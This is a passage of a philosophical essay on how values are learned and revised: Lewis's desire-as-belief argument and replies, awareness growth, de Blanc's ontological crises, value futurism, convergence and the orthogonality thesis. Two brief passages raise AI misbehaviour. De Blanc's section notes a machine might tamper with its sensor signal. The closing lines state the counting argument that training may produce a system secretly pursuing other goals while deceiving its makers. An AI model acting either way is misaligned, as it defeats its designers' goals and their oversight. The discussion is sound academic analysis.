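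This can fail after ordinary learning. Suppose Ann is indoors and assigns a probability of 0.5 to the boats being in and 0.5 to it being good for them to be in. She treats the two as independent.

1. By desire-as-belief, she wants the boats to be in to degree 0.5.
2. A neighbour she trusts completely says, "Either the boats are in or it would be good if they were." This rules out one of four equally likely combinations.
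3. In two of the three that remain, it is good for the boats to be in. Its probability is now 2/3, so she should want it to degree 2/3.
4. She looks out of the window and sees that the boats are in. Two combinations remain, and it is good for the boats to be in in only one of them.
5. By desire-as-belief, how much she wants it drops to 1/2. By invariance, it stays at 2/3.

Lewis thought it unreasonable to give up the standard rule for updating probabilities, so he rejected desire-as-belief. The argument alarmed some realists. Graham Oddie thought it wasn't sound, but Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, quote his remark that if it were, it would come as close as any argument could to reducing realism about value to absurdity.

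### The replies to Lewis

Bradley and List show that desire-as-belief and invariance conflict only if A's being true is correlated with A's being good. If A is purely factual, "A is good" is purely evaluative, and Ann initially treats facts and values as independent, then learning purely factual information will never create such a correlation. The neighbour's remark created one because it was about both the boats and what would be good.

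Once there is a correlation, we no longer have much reason to believe invariance. Before Ann looked out of the window, she knew that if the boats weren't in, it would be good for them to be. Seeing them in ruled out the possibility that they weren't, so unsurprisingly she became less sure that their being in was good. Bradley and List conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only when one of its premises is implausible.

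Their result applies to fewer everyday judgments than it may seem to. In the village, whether "it would be good for the boats to stay ashore" is true under S depends on whether fish feel pain, so the claim isn't purely evaluative. Bradley and List think desire-as-belief is most plausible for complete factual possibilities. "It would be bad if things were exactly like *this*", said of such a possibility, is purely evaluative, because only the value system affects whether it is true.

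Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, go further and argue that invariance is false. Lewis was using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which how much you want something is, roughly, how welcome the news of it would be. Suppose a boat is missing, and its safe return would be 10 units better than its loss. If the chances are even, news of its return is worth +5 and news of its loss −5. If its return becomes 90% likely, the values become +1 and −9, because their probability-weighted average must stay at zero. Once you know the boat is back, hearing so again is worth nothing. These values change with the probability, which conflicts with invariance. The conflict is easy to miss, and according to *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Jeffrey himself accepted a thesis that implies invariance.

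But your values don't change when the boat comes in. You still value its return 10 units more than its loss, and only the zero point has moved. Stefánsson and Bradley use this to reassure realists, who can accept that wants vary with probability if the ranking of worlds doesn't.

Lewis defended invariance by asking how good it would be if pain were the only good thing and we were all about to suffer excruciating pain for ever. He thought he had to call this good, because the case includes the hypothesis that pain is good. He argued that if a case includes the whole truth about what is good, our opinions about value can't affect how highly we rate it. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that this argument requires self-referential claims of the form "such-and-such is true, and it would be good if this whole claim were true". Pairs of facts and value systems don't contain claims like that, because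 the value system in a pair doesn't assign a value to the pair itself.

Stefánsson and Bradley still reject the simple desire-as-belief thesis, for a different reason. Suppose you are sailing with two friends and both fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save either one, so the thesis implies that you desire each rescue to a degree near 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, but no probability can be near 2. With six friends in the water, the same reasoning would limit your confidence that it would be good to save a given one to at most 1/6. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests that opponents of Hume might escape Lewis's argument by adopting causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for, but the drowning example is a problem for that version too.

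The obvious repair is to let goodness come in degrees. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that how much a rational person wants A, written V(A), equals how much good she expects from it. The formula is V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A), where Gᵢ is the claim that the world is good to degree i. If saving one friend would certainly do 10 units of good and saving both would certainly do 20, she wants the second twice as much, and no probability has to exceed 1.

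This has a problem of its own when you learn A. The probabilities on the right stay the same, since they were already conditional on A, but on Jeffrey's theory the left side moves towards zero. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that the content of "good to degree i" changes as you learn, because it measures goodness from a zero point that depends on what you already expect. Hájek and Pettit had similarly suggested that if "good" depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, as "here" depends on where she is, then the claim that A is good can shift with her desire. Lewis called this too easy a victory, since we would have no reason to think that a claim chosen to fit a person's desires was about what is objectively good. His objection has some force if "good" can shift in any way at all, but much less if only the zero point moves, which doesn't change the ranking.

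Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, accepts invariance. He argues that if desire-as-belief is true, the probability that A is good must equal the probability that something good happens *given* A. That probability already assumes A, so learning A can't change it. He locates the mistake in Ann's four combinations, which he says misrepresent how the two claims are related. He acknowledges Lewis's separate argument that no claim's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way, but considers it controversial.

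The replies remove Lewis's reason for thinking that Ann couldn't rationally adjust her desires to fit her probabilities about facts and values. But they don't establish that desires are beliefs about the good, and followers of Hume can accept Broome's formula too.

### Learning what one values

As Stefánsson and Bradley point out, "A is good" could mean that A would satisfy the person's own desires. The mathematics doesn't require it to mean that A is good regardless of what anyone thinks. People can also be unsure about their own desires. Ann might have 0.4 confidence that she cares about fish, and later find out that she does.

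Suppose a fisherman who has always said he holds H watches a fish gasping on the deck and finds that he can't bear it. He may have learnt something about fish, such as that they seem to feel pain. He may have learnt that he had cared about them for years without admitting it. If he has always killed his catch quickly, that is some evidence that he had. Or he may have started caring only that morning, in which case his values changed and he discovered nothing about them. He might not be able to tell which of these happened.

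S may be wrong even if he is sure that he has always cared about fish. Similarly, voting for Meane may reveal that you care more about philosophical ability than about pleasant company, but you can still wonder whether you should.

The fisherman can treat his reaction as evidence for S if he thinks he would be more likely to have it if S were correct. Ann needed the same kind of link for the historian's discovery, and he has to defend his in the same way. If he had just read that people pity any animal with large eyes, he might decide that his reaction showed very little about right and wrong. On Street's view of reasons, learning what he values is much more closely connected to learning what he ought to do. If he would still care about fish after reflecting on that concern alongside everything else he values, he has learnt that he has a reason to spare them.

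## How new concepts and new abilities test old values

Everything Ann has learnt so far has ruled out possibilities she already had in mind. People also come across possibilities they had never considered, when they gain a new ability or a new idea. Values that seemed settled may then give no clear answer about them, or people who had always agreed may find that they disagree.

### Rules that agree until someone builds a fish farm

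Suppose the villagers judge their actions by the effects on fish. Rule A is to minimise pain, and rule B is to maximise pleasure minus pain. Fishing causes 10 units of pain and no pleasure, and stopping causes neither. For generations these are the only options. Then someone works out how to build a farm where fish have a pleasant life and a painful death.

| Option | Pain | Pleasure | Score under A | Score under B |
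|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop fishing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Build the fish farm | 10 | 30 | **−10** | **+20** |

Under A, the farm is as bad as fishing and worse than stopping, while under B it is the best thing the village could do. Each side may accuse the other of giving up the values they used to share, but perhaps nobody's values have changed. The two rules gave every earlier option the same score, so past agreement couldn't show which rule anyone held.

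Past agreement also fits infinitely many other rules. Suppose a villager multiplies pleasure by some weight k before subtracting pain. While pleasure is always zero, k makes no difference. The farm scores 30k − 10, which is better than stopping only if k is more than 1/3, so a vote on the farm shows only whether each villager's k is above or below 1/3. A second farm with 10 units of pain and 15 of pleasure would split the first farm's supporters at k = 2/3.

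A philosopher could have asked about the farm before anyone could build it. This is partly why thought experiments are useful, but they only help if somebody thinks of the right case.

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander (2018) describes the same pattern in the meanings of everyday words such as "strong" and "happy". People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, so "strong" is a useful word, but the person with the strongest arm probably doesn't have the strongest grip. Scandinavian countries rank as the happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries do when researchers ask about positive emotions. A child learns the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. If she later has to decide whether a Finn who is satisfied with life but feels little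 joy is happier than a Costa Rican who feels great joy but is dissatisfied, she will have an opinion, but nothing she was taught determines what it will be.

Alexander thinks moral theories diverge in the same way, but more sharply. Nearly all of them imply that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Taken to the limit, utilitarianism would require filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality would require spending all our time singing hymns. He concedes that the comparison with grip strength fails here, because the runner-up for strongest grip still has strong arms, whereas a believer would find the rats abominable. He prefers to compare moral theories to train lines that share a track through San Francisco and then run to opposite ends of the map.

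The same thing can happen within one person. Alexander's intuitions tell him to follow all the lines at once, so wherever he ends up, he will have gone badly wrong by some standard he cares about. One reader objected that his disgust at both destinations must come from a moral system he already has. Another replied that someone can react strongly without having such a system. That seems right. If a villager dislikes both a ban on the farm and a coastline covered with farms, then neither A nor B is all she cares about, but she need not already have a third rule that would settle every case.

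Alexander says this is a problem only for people like him, who think morality depends on our conception of it, and that others can just do what is actually right. But a realist still has to find out what is right, and if her evidence consists of verdicts on familiar cases, it supports A and B equally.

The farm doesn't add to the possible value systems. A and B are complete rules, so they already implied different judgments of the farm before anyone could build it. But if a villager never had a complete rule, only a habit of disliking fish pain, she has to extend her values to cover the farm, and nothing in her past determines how.

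### Becoming aware of new possibilities

The villagers already had the ideas of pain and pleasure before the farm came along, but sometimes a person begins to consider a possibility that had never occurred to her. This is called *awareness growth*. Columbus could plan for losing ships, turning back or reaching India, but he couldn't plan for discovering a new continent. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) gives this example and also mentions the French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that mosquitoes carrying yellow fever were breeding in the bowls.

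In the model that Karni and Vierø use, a *state* specifies which outcome each available act would lead to. With two acts and two outcomes, there are four states. If a person discovers a third outcome, there are nine, because each act could now lead to any of the three. If she discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because the new act could lead to either outcome in each of the original four states.

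When Ann learnt that fish feel pain, the possibilities that remained gained probability in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism applies the same rule in reverse, so the old possibilities lose probability in proportion when new ones are added. Suppose Ann finds dead herring on the beach and gives a probability of 0.6 to cold water as the cause and 0.4 to disease. A visitor then tells her about algae that use up the oxygen in the sea, which she had never heard of. If she gives the algae 0.5, she should give cold water 0.3 and disease 0.2, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. The rule doesn't determine how probable she should think the algae are. Karni and Vierø reply that the usual theory doesn't determine people's starting probabilities either.

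They also assume, as an axiom, that a person's ranking of gambles on the old outcomes stays the same when she learns about new ones, so their theory can't be evidence that discoveries leave old values unchanged. The axiom is also easy to satisfy. Villagers who follow A and villagers who follow B both still rate stopping 10 points above fishing after they hear about the farm, so both satisfy it, even though they disagree completely about the farm.

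In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2016) allow for people who expect discoveries they can't yet imagine and assign a utility to them in advance. A villager might dread anything new. But that general dread wouldn't determine what she thought of the farm once she understood it.

### Why the ratios can change

Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner going into your best friend's house after she told you she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests a possibility you hadn't thought of, that they are planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, so the ratio of the two probabilities changes even though you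 haven't been irrational.

The relative probability of two old possibilities can change even if a new idea only divides them up further. Suppose a cinema is showing either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. It occurs to you for the first time that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded and would choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did before.

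A defender of the rule could say that these cases have two stages, in which you first become aware of a possibility, without changing the old ratios, and then learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing in the second stage seems to count as new evidence. They think a new idea can change how a person understands the old ones, so there may be no clear line between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't.

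They suggest keeping the rule where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. Mahtani (2021) uses two cases with the same structure to argue, in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, that this doesn't work either.

In the first case, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a probability of 0.5. Then you realise that there might be another tenant. It seems reasonable to keep treating Bob and the landlord as equally likely, so the probability that the singer is a tenant goes up. In the second case, a fair coin is about to be tossed, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. If you kept treating heads and the lion as equally likely, the probability of heads would fall below 0.5, which is absurd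 for a fair coin. Heads should stay at 0.5, with the other 0.5 divided between the lion and Stonehenge.

The difference matters for values too. Suppose Ann gives H a probability of 0.6 and S 0.4, and S is the only system she knows of in which fish matter. She then hears about a third system, T, which gives fish pain and human hunger equal weight.

| | H | S | T | Fish count (S or T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
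| Before she hears of T | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
| If T is like the second tenant | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.2 | **0.52** |
| If T is like Stonehenge | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.4** |

In the middle row, Ann goes from thinking fish probably don't count to thinking they probably do, just because she has heard of another theory. Whether that is reasonable depends on where her original 0.4 came from. If she asked whether animals matter at all and decided they probably didn't, T is like Stonehenge. If she compared H and S as two separate proposals, T may be more like the second tenant. We can't tell from the numbers 0.6 and 0.4 which she did. This supports Mahtani's view that we need to consider how a person was already disposed to treat possibilities she hadn't thought of.

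By contrast, Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, thinks we need an account of how the set of possibilities changes before we can say how a person should spread her beliefs over the new set.

### When a value is about something that doesn't exist

Some discoveries rule out old possibilities as well as adding new ones. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the original theory to cases where finding a new outcome rules out some old states. Losing those states is a serious problem if a person's values were about them.

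de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. An ontology, in this sense, is an agent's model of what the world contains. He imagines a machine that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers have defined by the movement of atoms. If they give it quantum physics instead, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

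Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the machine's sensors detect, since the sensors stay the same. De Blanc objects that people who build machines want changes in the world. A sensor signal only stands in for those changes, and a machine might tamper with it. He instead proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one.

1. The old model comes with a utility function, which gives each of its states a number.
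2. For each state in the new model, find the old states that it most resembles, and express the match in probabilities.
3. The utility of the new state is the average utility of those old states, weighted by the probabilities.

Two states resemble each other if they produce similar observations and lead to similar results when the agent acts, whatever the programmer calls them. De Blanc looks for a map from the new model to the old one, and another map back, that together let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

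He tests the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see when it is at either end, but the squares in between look the same. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best map his program finds matches the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and the squares next to the new ends with those next to the old ends. The middle square matches each of the old inner squares with a probability of about one half. The translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

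But that goal is unusually easy to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third square from the left. In a corridor of four, that is also the second square from the right. With de Blanc's map, the second square from the right in the new corridor has a utility of 1, and the third from the left has about 0.5. This is fine if the agent's designer wanted it to stay one step from the right-hand end, but not if she wanted it to stay two steps from the left-hand end. In the old corridor the two wishes couldn't conflict, just as A and B couldn't conflict before the farm. The map depends only on the structure of the two models, so it is the same whichever she wanted.

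Ignoring what the states are called causes a worse problem. Suppose the villagers believe in a sea spirit whose anger brings storms, and they think its anger is terrible in itself. They later learn that storms come from low air pressure. If low pressure behaves in the new theory exactly as the spirit's anger did in the old one, de Blanc's conditions require the map to match the two perfectly. The villagers would then have to regard low pressure as terrible in itself. Surely most of them would stop worrying about the spirit and mind low pressure only because it brings storms that wreck boats.

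De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it applies only to certain models and would take too much computation for large ones. He also thinks people go through such crises and that it would help to know how they deal with them. One reader of Alexander's essay asks what someone who cares about the total happiness in the universe would care about if there were no such total.

This problem doesn't arise for a value system as defined here, because it already covers worlds with spirits and worlds without them. It arises for people because they state their values in the terms of whatever theory they believe. The villagers may never have asked what would matter if there were no spirit. If they cared about the spirit because they thought it wrong to torment any creature that can suffer, they can apply the same principle to fish. If they cared about the spirit only for its own sake, their old value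 is still coherent but applies to nothing in the actual world.

### Danaher's map of possible values

Some philosophers study how people's values might change in future, especially in response to technology. Danaher (2021), in *Axiological Futurism*, uses the term *axiological possibility space* for the set of all possible axiologies, or theories of what is good and bad. For Danaher, an axiology specifies which things are good or bad, whose good matters, how these goods and beings rank, and whether people should maximise the goods, protect them or treat them in some other way.

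He gives ten examples of goods, including pleasure, knowledge, friendship and food. Ten goods make 1,024 possible lists, counting the empty one. He also mentions about six views of which beings matter, from only humans to all living things and beyond. Combining these views with the lists gives more than 6,000 possibilities, not counting different rankings.

According to Danaher, a system of values can change in only a few ways. People can add or remove goods, widen or narrow the circle of beings that matter, or rank the goods differently. He distinguishes intellectual causes of change, such as arguments that expose an inconsistency, from material ones, such as new machines, and thinks most real changes involve both. For example, he thinks it is probably not a coincidence that countries abolished slavery after the industrial revolution had begun, since machines had reduced the demand for slave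 labour.

This example shows how hard it is to infer a change in basic values from a change in behaviour. Danaher says that the end of slavery could be a widening of the circle or a change in ranking. For some people it could be neither, because they may always have thought slavery wrong but been unwilling to accept the losses from ending it until machines reduced those losses. Others came to see enslaved people as their equals, and we can't tell from the date of abolition how many people were in each group.

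Danaher's space also contains axiologies that nobody is likely to adopt, such as one in which the only good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. He thinks futurists can set these aside and focus on the goods and beings that moral theories already recognise.

Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, thinks Danaher's list of ten goods is too static. Sustainability, for example, became a widely shared value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and Hopster doesn't think it reduces to any of the ten. Privacy used to be mainly about physical space and is now largely about information. Values can also disappear. In England, whether someone's parents were married was a serious moral matter until the early twentieth century, but hardly anyone there cares today.

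Hopster proposes a stricter test for which possibilities futurists should study. A *realistic* possibility has to be compatible with what we know, and we also need some positive reason to think it could come about, such as a mechanism we understand or a historical precedent. A world that values nothing but knee-scratching passes the first part of the test but fails the second. What is realistic also changes with circumstances, which can turn a remote possibility into a near one.

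Hopster's test is sensible for planning, but it measures something much narrower than openness. Nobody knows of a mechanism that would make a whole society share Caligula's values, but that doesn't make them incoherent. A value could also pass the test easily and still be wrong. Both philosophers mainly describe what people might come to value, although each also discusses how to use such forecasts to decide what to aim for.

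### Whether the values are new

Hopster's examples may not be new *basic* values. If forests, fish and oil could never run out and using them did no damage, most people would probably stop caring about sustainability. This suggests that sustainability derives from an older concern for future generations, together with new knowledge about what we are using up. But someone who still thought it wrong to take more than we need would have a different basic value. Privacy is harder to classify. Many people would mind being watched even by someone who would never reveal or use what he saw. They may value privacy for its own sake, or value dignity and think that being watched violates it.

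The ventilator is a good test because it separated the loss of brain function from the loss of breathing and heartbeat. Until the middle of the twentieth century, when any one of these stopped for good, the others stopped soon afterwards. A doctor who thought that life ended with the heartbeat and a doctor who thought it ended with the brain would have agreed about almost every patient. In the 1950s hospitals began to use mechanical ventilators widely. These could keep air moving through the lungs of someone whose brain had permanently stopped working, and because the heart can beat without signals from the brain, it often kept beating for days or longer. The patient was warm and had a pulse, but would never wake up or breathe unaided.

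In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat such patients as dead. It mentioned the burden on families and hospitals, and said that outdated criteria for death could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant the year before. Many countries have since accepted some version of brain death, but some people, including some Orthodox Jews, still hold that a person whose heart is beating is alive.

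The doctors may have discovered what they had cared about all along. On this account, they had always valued the capacity to think and feel, and the heartbeat was only a sign of it, so the new rule followed from an old value once the sign became unreliable. Or they may have had no view about such patients, because there had been none, and had to decide. The committee's reasons fit this second account better, since the cost of a hospital bed and the need for organs are not evidence about what makes a life matter. But the committee also relied on very old values, such as sparing families pain and saving other patients. So we don't need to suppose that anyone acquired a new basic value, since the old ones may have allowed more than one answer.

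The new concept didn't settle the matter for everyone. A doctor and a patient's daughter can agree about every scan and monitor reading and still disagree about whether to switch off the ventilator. Each may think the other is misusing the word "dead". If they both stop using it, as the H villager could stop using "cruel", they still have to decide what they owe to a man whose heart is beating and whose brain will never work again. If the daughter is certain that he will never feel anything again and expects no miracle, but would still keep the ventilator running, then his heartbeat matters to her in itself. It may always have mattered to her in this way without her having a reason to notice.

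## Whether better-informed minds would agree in values

The doctor and the daughter agree about every scan, but neither knows everything. If they knew all the facts, understood each other's experience and made no mistakes in reasoning, they might agree about the ventilator too. Openness doesn't rule this out, since everyone might choose the same value system even if other systems were also coherent. Hardly anybody prefers the taste of sawdust to that of bread, for example, though a person could coherently do so.

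Realists would treat agreement among well-informed people as evidence of the truth about value, much as agreement among careful astronomers is evidence about the stars. Other philosophers think that moral truth is whatever people would accept after ideal reflection, so on their view there may be no moral truth if people would still disagree after such reflection.

### Smith and Parfit

Michael Smith's account of reasons in *The Moral Problem* (1994) depends heavily on agreement. He argued that what a person has reason to do in a situation is what she would want herself to do there if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and reasons well about her desires, which includes looking for general desires that would explain and unify her more specific ones. For example, a villager who hates to see dogs, pigs and horses in pain might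 come to care about pain as such, and so about the pain of fish.

Smith also thought that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same situation. They could still live differently because their situations differ. A villager who is allergic to herring should avoid it and her neighbour needn't, but both would agree about what anyone with the allergy should do. Smith thought that if fully rational people still disagreed about what to do in the same situation, there would be no reasons of the kind that morality claims to give us.

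He admitted that nothing guarantees agreement, but he thought the record of moral argument was encouraging. People once disagreed deeply about slavery and democracy, and most of those disputes are over. He suspected that in the disputes that persist, some people were following an authority instead of thinking freely.

However, people can unify their desires in more than one way. An H villager who hates seeing animals in pain might decide that this feeling is useful because it makes people kinder to one another, and that only human interests matter in themselves. Street's coherent eccentrics are a more extreme case. Smith could say that a fully rational person must care about suffering, but then he would be assuming part of what agreement was supposed to show.

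Derek Parfit also hoped for agreement. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* he wrote that non-religious ethics was still very young and that high hopes for it were reasonable. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories, including Kant's and a form of consequentialism, were like climbers going up different sides of one mountain. He also claimed that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences.

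Unlike Smith, Parfit didn't think reasons depend on what anyone would want. He needed agreement because he thought we know about reasons partly through intuition, and intuition would be hard to trust if it led equally careful people to opposite conclusions. But his claim is hard to test, because whenever two well-informed people disagree, a defender can say that something is still distorting the judgment of one of them. The claim has content only if we can recognise a distortion without first deciding who is right.

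### The decline of slavery

Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1750. It is now illegal almost everywhere, and hardly anyone defends it in public. This looks like a case where people thought harder about a moral question and came to agree.

Money may have mattered more than argument in turning Britain against slavery. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against it as its West Indian sugar colonies became less important to its economy. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable when Britain banned it in 1807. If Drescher is right, the campaigners persuaded a country to act against its economic interest, which is better evidence for Smith.

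Agreement can also spread by force. Britain used its navy and treaties to press other countries to give up the slave trade, and slavery in the American South ended with a war. If one powerful village made twenty others give up fishing, twenty-one villages would have the same rule, but only one would have adopted it after reflection. To support convergence, a historian would need to find societies that reached the same conclusion separately.

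People who defended slavery held many false beliefs, especially about the abilities and feelings of the people they enslaved. Correcting these beliefs could change a derived value without changing any basic one. The decline of slavery is therefore good evidence that people who share basic values will often agree once they get the facts right and no longer profit from getting them wrong. It is much weaker evidence that people with different basic values would come to agree.

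### Whether the order of reflection matters

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questioned the idea of a fully informed person. Some theories hold that a person's good is whatever she would want for herself if she knew, vividly and from the inside, what each of her possible lives would be like. Rosati objected that a person can appreciate some lives only if she has a certain character and hasn't had certain other experiences. For example, a woman who has spent years in a city can't know what it is like never to have wondered about leaving her village. If she forgets the city, she no longer knows what living there is like. There may be no single point of view from which anyone could compare all the lives, and the result of the comparison may depend on which experiences come first.

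When Ann updated her probabilities, the order in which she learnt about the fish and the food made no difference. But people don't form all their moral views this way. Suppose a villager knows that fishing causes fish great pain and that its only benefit is to save money. She hears three claims and finds each convincing.

1. Equal pains matter equally, whoever feels them.
2. It is wrong to cause people great pain just to save money.
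3. It is not wrong to fish just to save money.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. If she accepts each claim she hears unless it conflicts with those she has already accepted, she will reject whichever one she hears last.

| Claim she hears last | What she ends up believing |
|---|---|
| Equal pains matter equally | Fish pain matters less than human pain, so fishing is fine |
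| It is wrong to cause people great pain just to save money | Fish pain matters as much as human pain, but saving money can justify causing either |
| It is not wrong to fish just to save money | Fishing is wrong |

All three results are coherent, and no further fact would correct any of them. A more careful thinker would consider all three claims before deciding, then give up the one she found least convincing. But her choice may depend on which claim she has lived by longest.

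The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a broader version of this problem in 2021. On one view, what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value, and Carlsmith asks which way of idealizing her is right. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, though it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. He may regard this change as brainwashing, even though he would regard it as insight after reading the novel. On this view, egoism is right for him if his ideal self has read it.

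The altruist's present attitudes may be a poor guide to whether the novel counts, because he may be undecided about that too, or wrong about which methods of reflection to trust. Asking which method he would choose if he were idealized assumes we already know how to idealize him. It also isn't enough that the person a method produces approves of it, since someone who had been brainwashed might be very grateful for it. Carlsmith adds that a person can always imagine a more thorough method, with more copies of himself checking each step for longer, so it is hard to say where the process should end.

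These problems would matter much less if every sensible method led to the same values. Carlsmith allows that this might happen, or that most methods might at least give some of the same results. But in a later essay series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith calls the idea that humans would reliably converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". That description seems fair. Rosati and Carlsmith give good reasons to think careful people could end up with very different values, but they don't show how often this would happen.

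### The orthogonality thesis

Humans have similar brains and upbringings, so they might agree for reasons that wouldn't apply to other minds. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Under this thesis, a machine could be much more intelligent than any human and want only to make paperclips.

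Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose an alien credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning.

The thesis is compatible with Smith's view. Bostrom points out that it is about intelligence, not rationality in a richer sense. If a fully rational agent has to care about certain things, the paperclip maker is not fully rational, however well it plans. Realists can accept the thesis too, because knowing what is right doesn't guarantee caring about it. The machine might know that S is correct and go on making paperclips. The thesis is also only a claim about what is possible, so it would still be true if nearly every intelligent mind that was ever built or evolved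 came to have the same values.

Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree. She rejects Yudkowsky's stronger version of orthogonality, the view that combining intelligence with one goal is no harder than combining it with another, apart from the difficulty of the goal itself. She also rejects the opposite view, that agents come to have the same final goals as their intelligence increases.

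One of her reasons is that simple agents tend to have incoherent preferences, while very intelligent ones face pressure to remove circles like Ann's. Another is that intelligent agents revise their picture of the world and so go through ontological crises like the ones de Blanc described. A third is that people who think more tend to notice similarities between cases they used to treat differently and adjust their values to match.

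Taylor also argues that you can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by looking at its choices. Suppose a villager called Cleo and her neighbour Dan each give staying ashore a value of 0.

| | Probability that fish feel pain | Value of fishing if they do | Value of fishing if they don't | Expected value of fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 0.5 | −10 | 4 | −3 |
| Dan | 0.8 | −6.25 | 10 | −3 |

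Dan thinks it more likely than Cleo does that fish feel pain, but he minds their pain less. His values are Cleo's divided by 1.6 if fish feel pain and by 0.4 if they don't, which cancels the difference in their probabilities. If this is true of all their options, Cleo and Dan will always make the same choices. They will also react to new evidence in the same way, as long as they agree about how strongly it supports each possibility.

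Taylor concludes that if reasoning changes beliefs, we shouldn't expect values to be a separate part of the mind that reasoning leaves unchanged. She considers this argument weaker than the one about coherence, and it has a gap, because Cleo and Dan may have different beliefs and different values even though nobody could tell from watching them. Her conclusion is also about how minds work, and a factual possibility can be paired with a value system even if no brain stores the two separately.

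Her best model of partial convergence is *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Some statements can never be proved or disproved from the axioms in use. Further computation makes the probabilities of these statements more consistent with one another, but it doesn't force them all to particular numbers. Moral reflection might similarly remove conflicts between a person's values without leading everyone to the same values.

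Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only about three degrees from complete convergence, though she says it is unclear what question she is answering. In a comment on her essay, Wei Dai replies that if advanced minds can end up with different values, and only some of the possible results match our values or what our values should be, their starting values matter as much as ever.

### Why a large space doesn't make agreement unlikely

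Even if value systems vastly outnumber people, their number doesn't determine how likely two people who reflect separately are to choose the same one. Suppose each person's reflection leads to value system *i* with probability pᵢ, independently of the other's. The probability that they agree is then Σ pᵢ², the sum of the squares of these probabilities.

The four village cases can be ranked in 75 ways, counting ties. If each ranking is equally likely, two people will agree about 1.3% of the time. But if reflection leads to one ranking with a probability of 0.9, and the other 74 share the remaining 0.1 equally, they will agree about 81% of the time. Adding a million rankings that nobody reaches would not change that percentage.

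We therefore need a *probability measure*, which assigns a probability to every part of the space. The obvious choice is to follow the *principle of indifference* and give possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them, but this principle can give different answers to the same question.

The fish farm, for example, has 30 units of pleasure and 10 of pain, so a villager favours it over stopping fishing if she thinks fewer than 3 units of pleasure make up for a unit of pain. Suppose we know only that each villager puts this number between 1 and 10. If we spread our probability evenly over that range, the chance that she favours the farm is 2/9, or about 22%. But we could also describe her view by how much pain a unit of pleasure makes up for, which is between 0.1 and 1. She favours the farm if this is more than 1/3, and an even spread makes the chance about 74%.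 The two descriptions cover the same possible views, and we know nothing about the villagers that favours using one over the other.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the same point with a puzzle from Joseph Bertrand. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle has no definite value until we specify how to choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

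### Counting the goals of a machine

The post is about *counting arguments*, which infer that something is likely because it can happen in more ways. One such argument is that training will probably produce an AI system that deceives its makers, because a system could do well in training while secretly pursuing almost any goal, whereas only a few goals would make it do well honestly.

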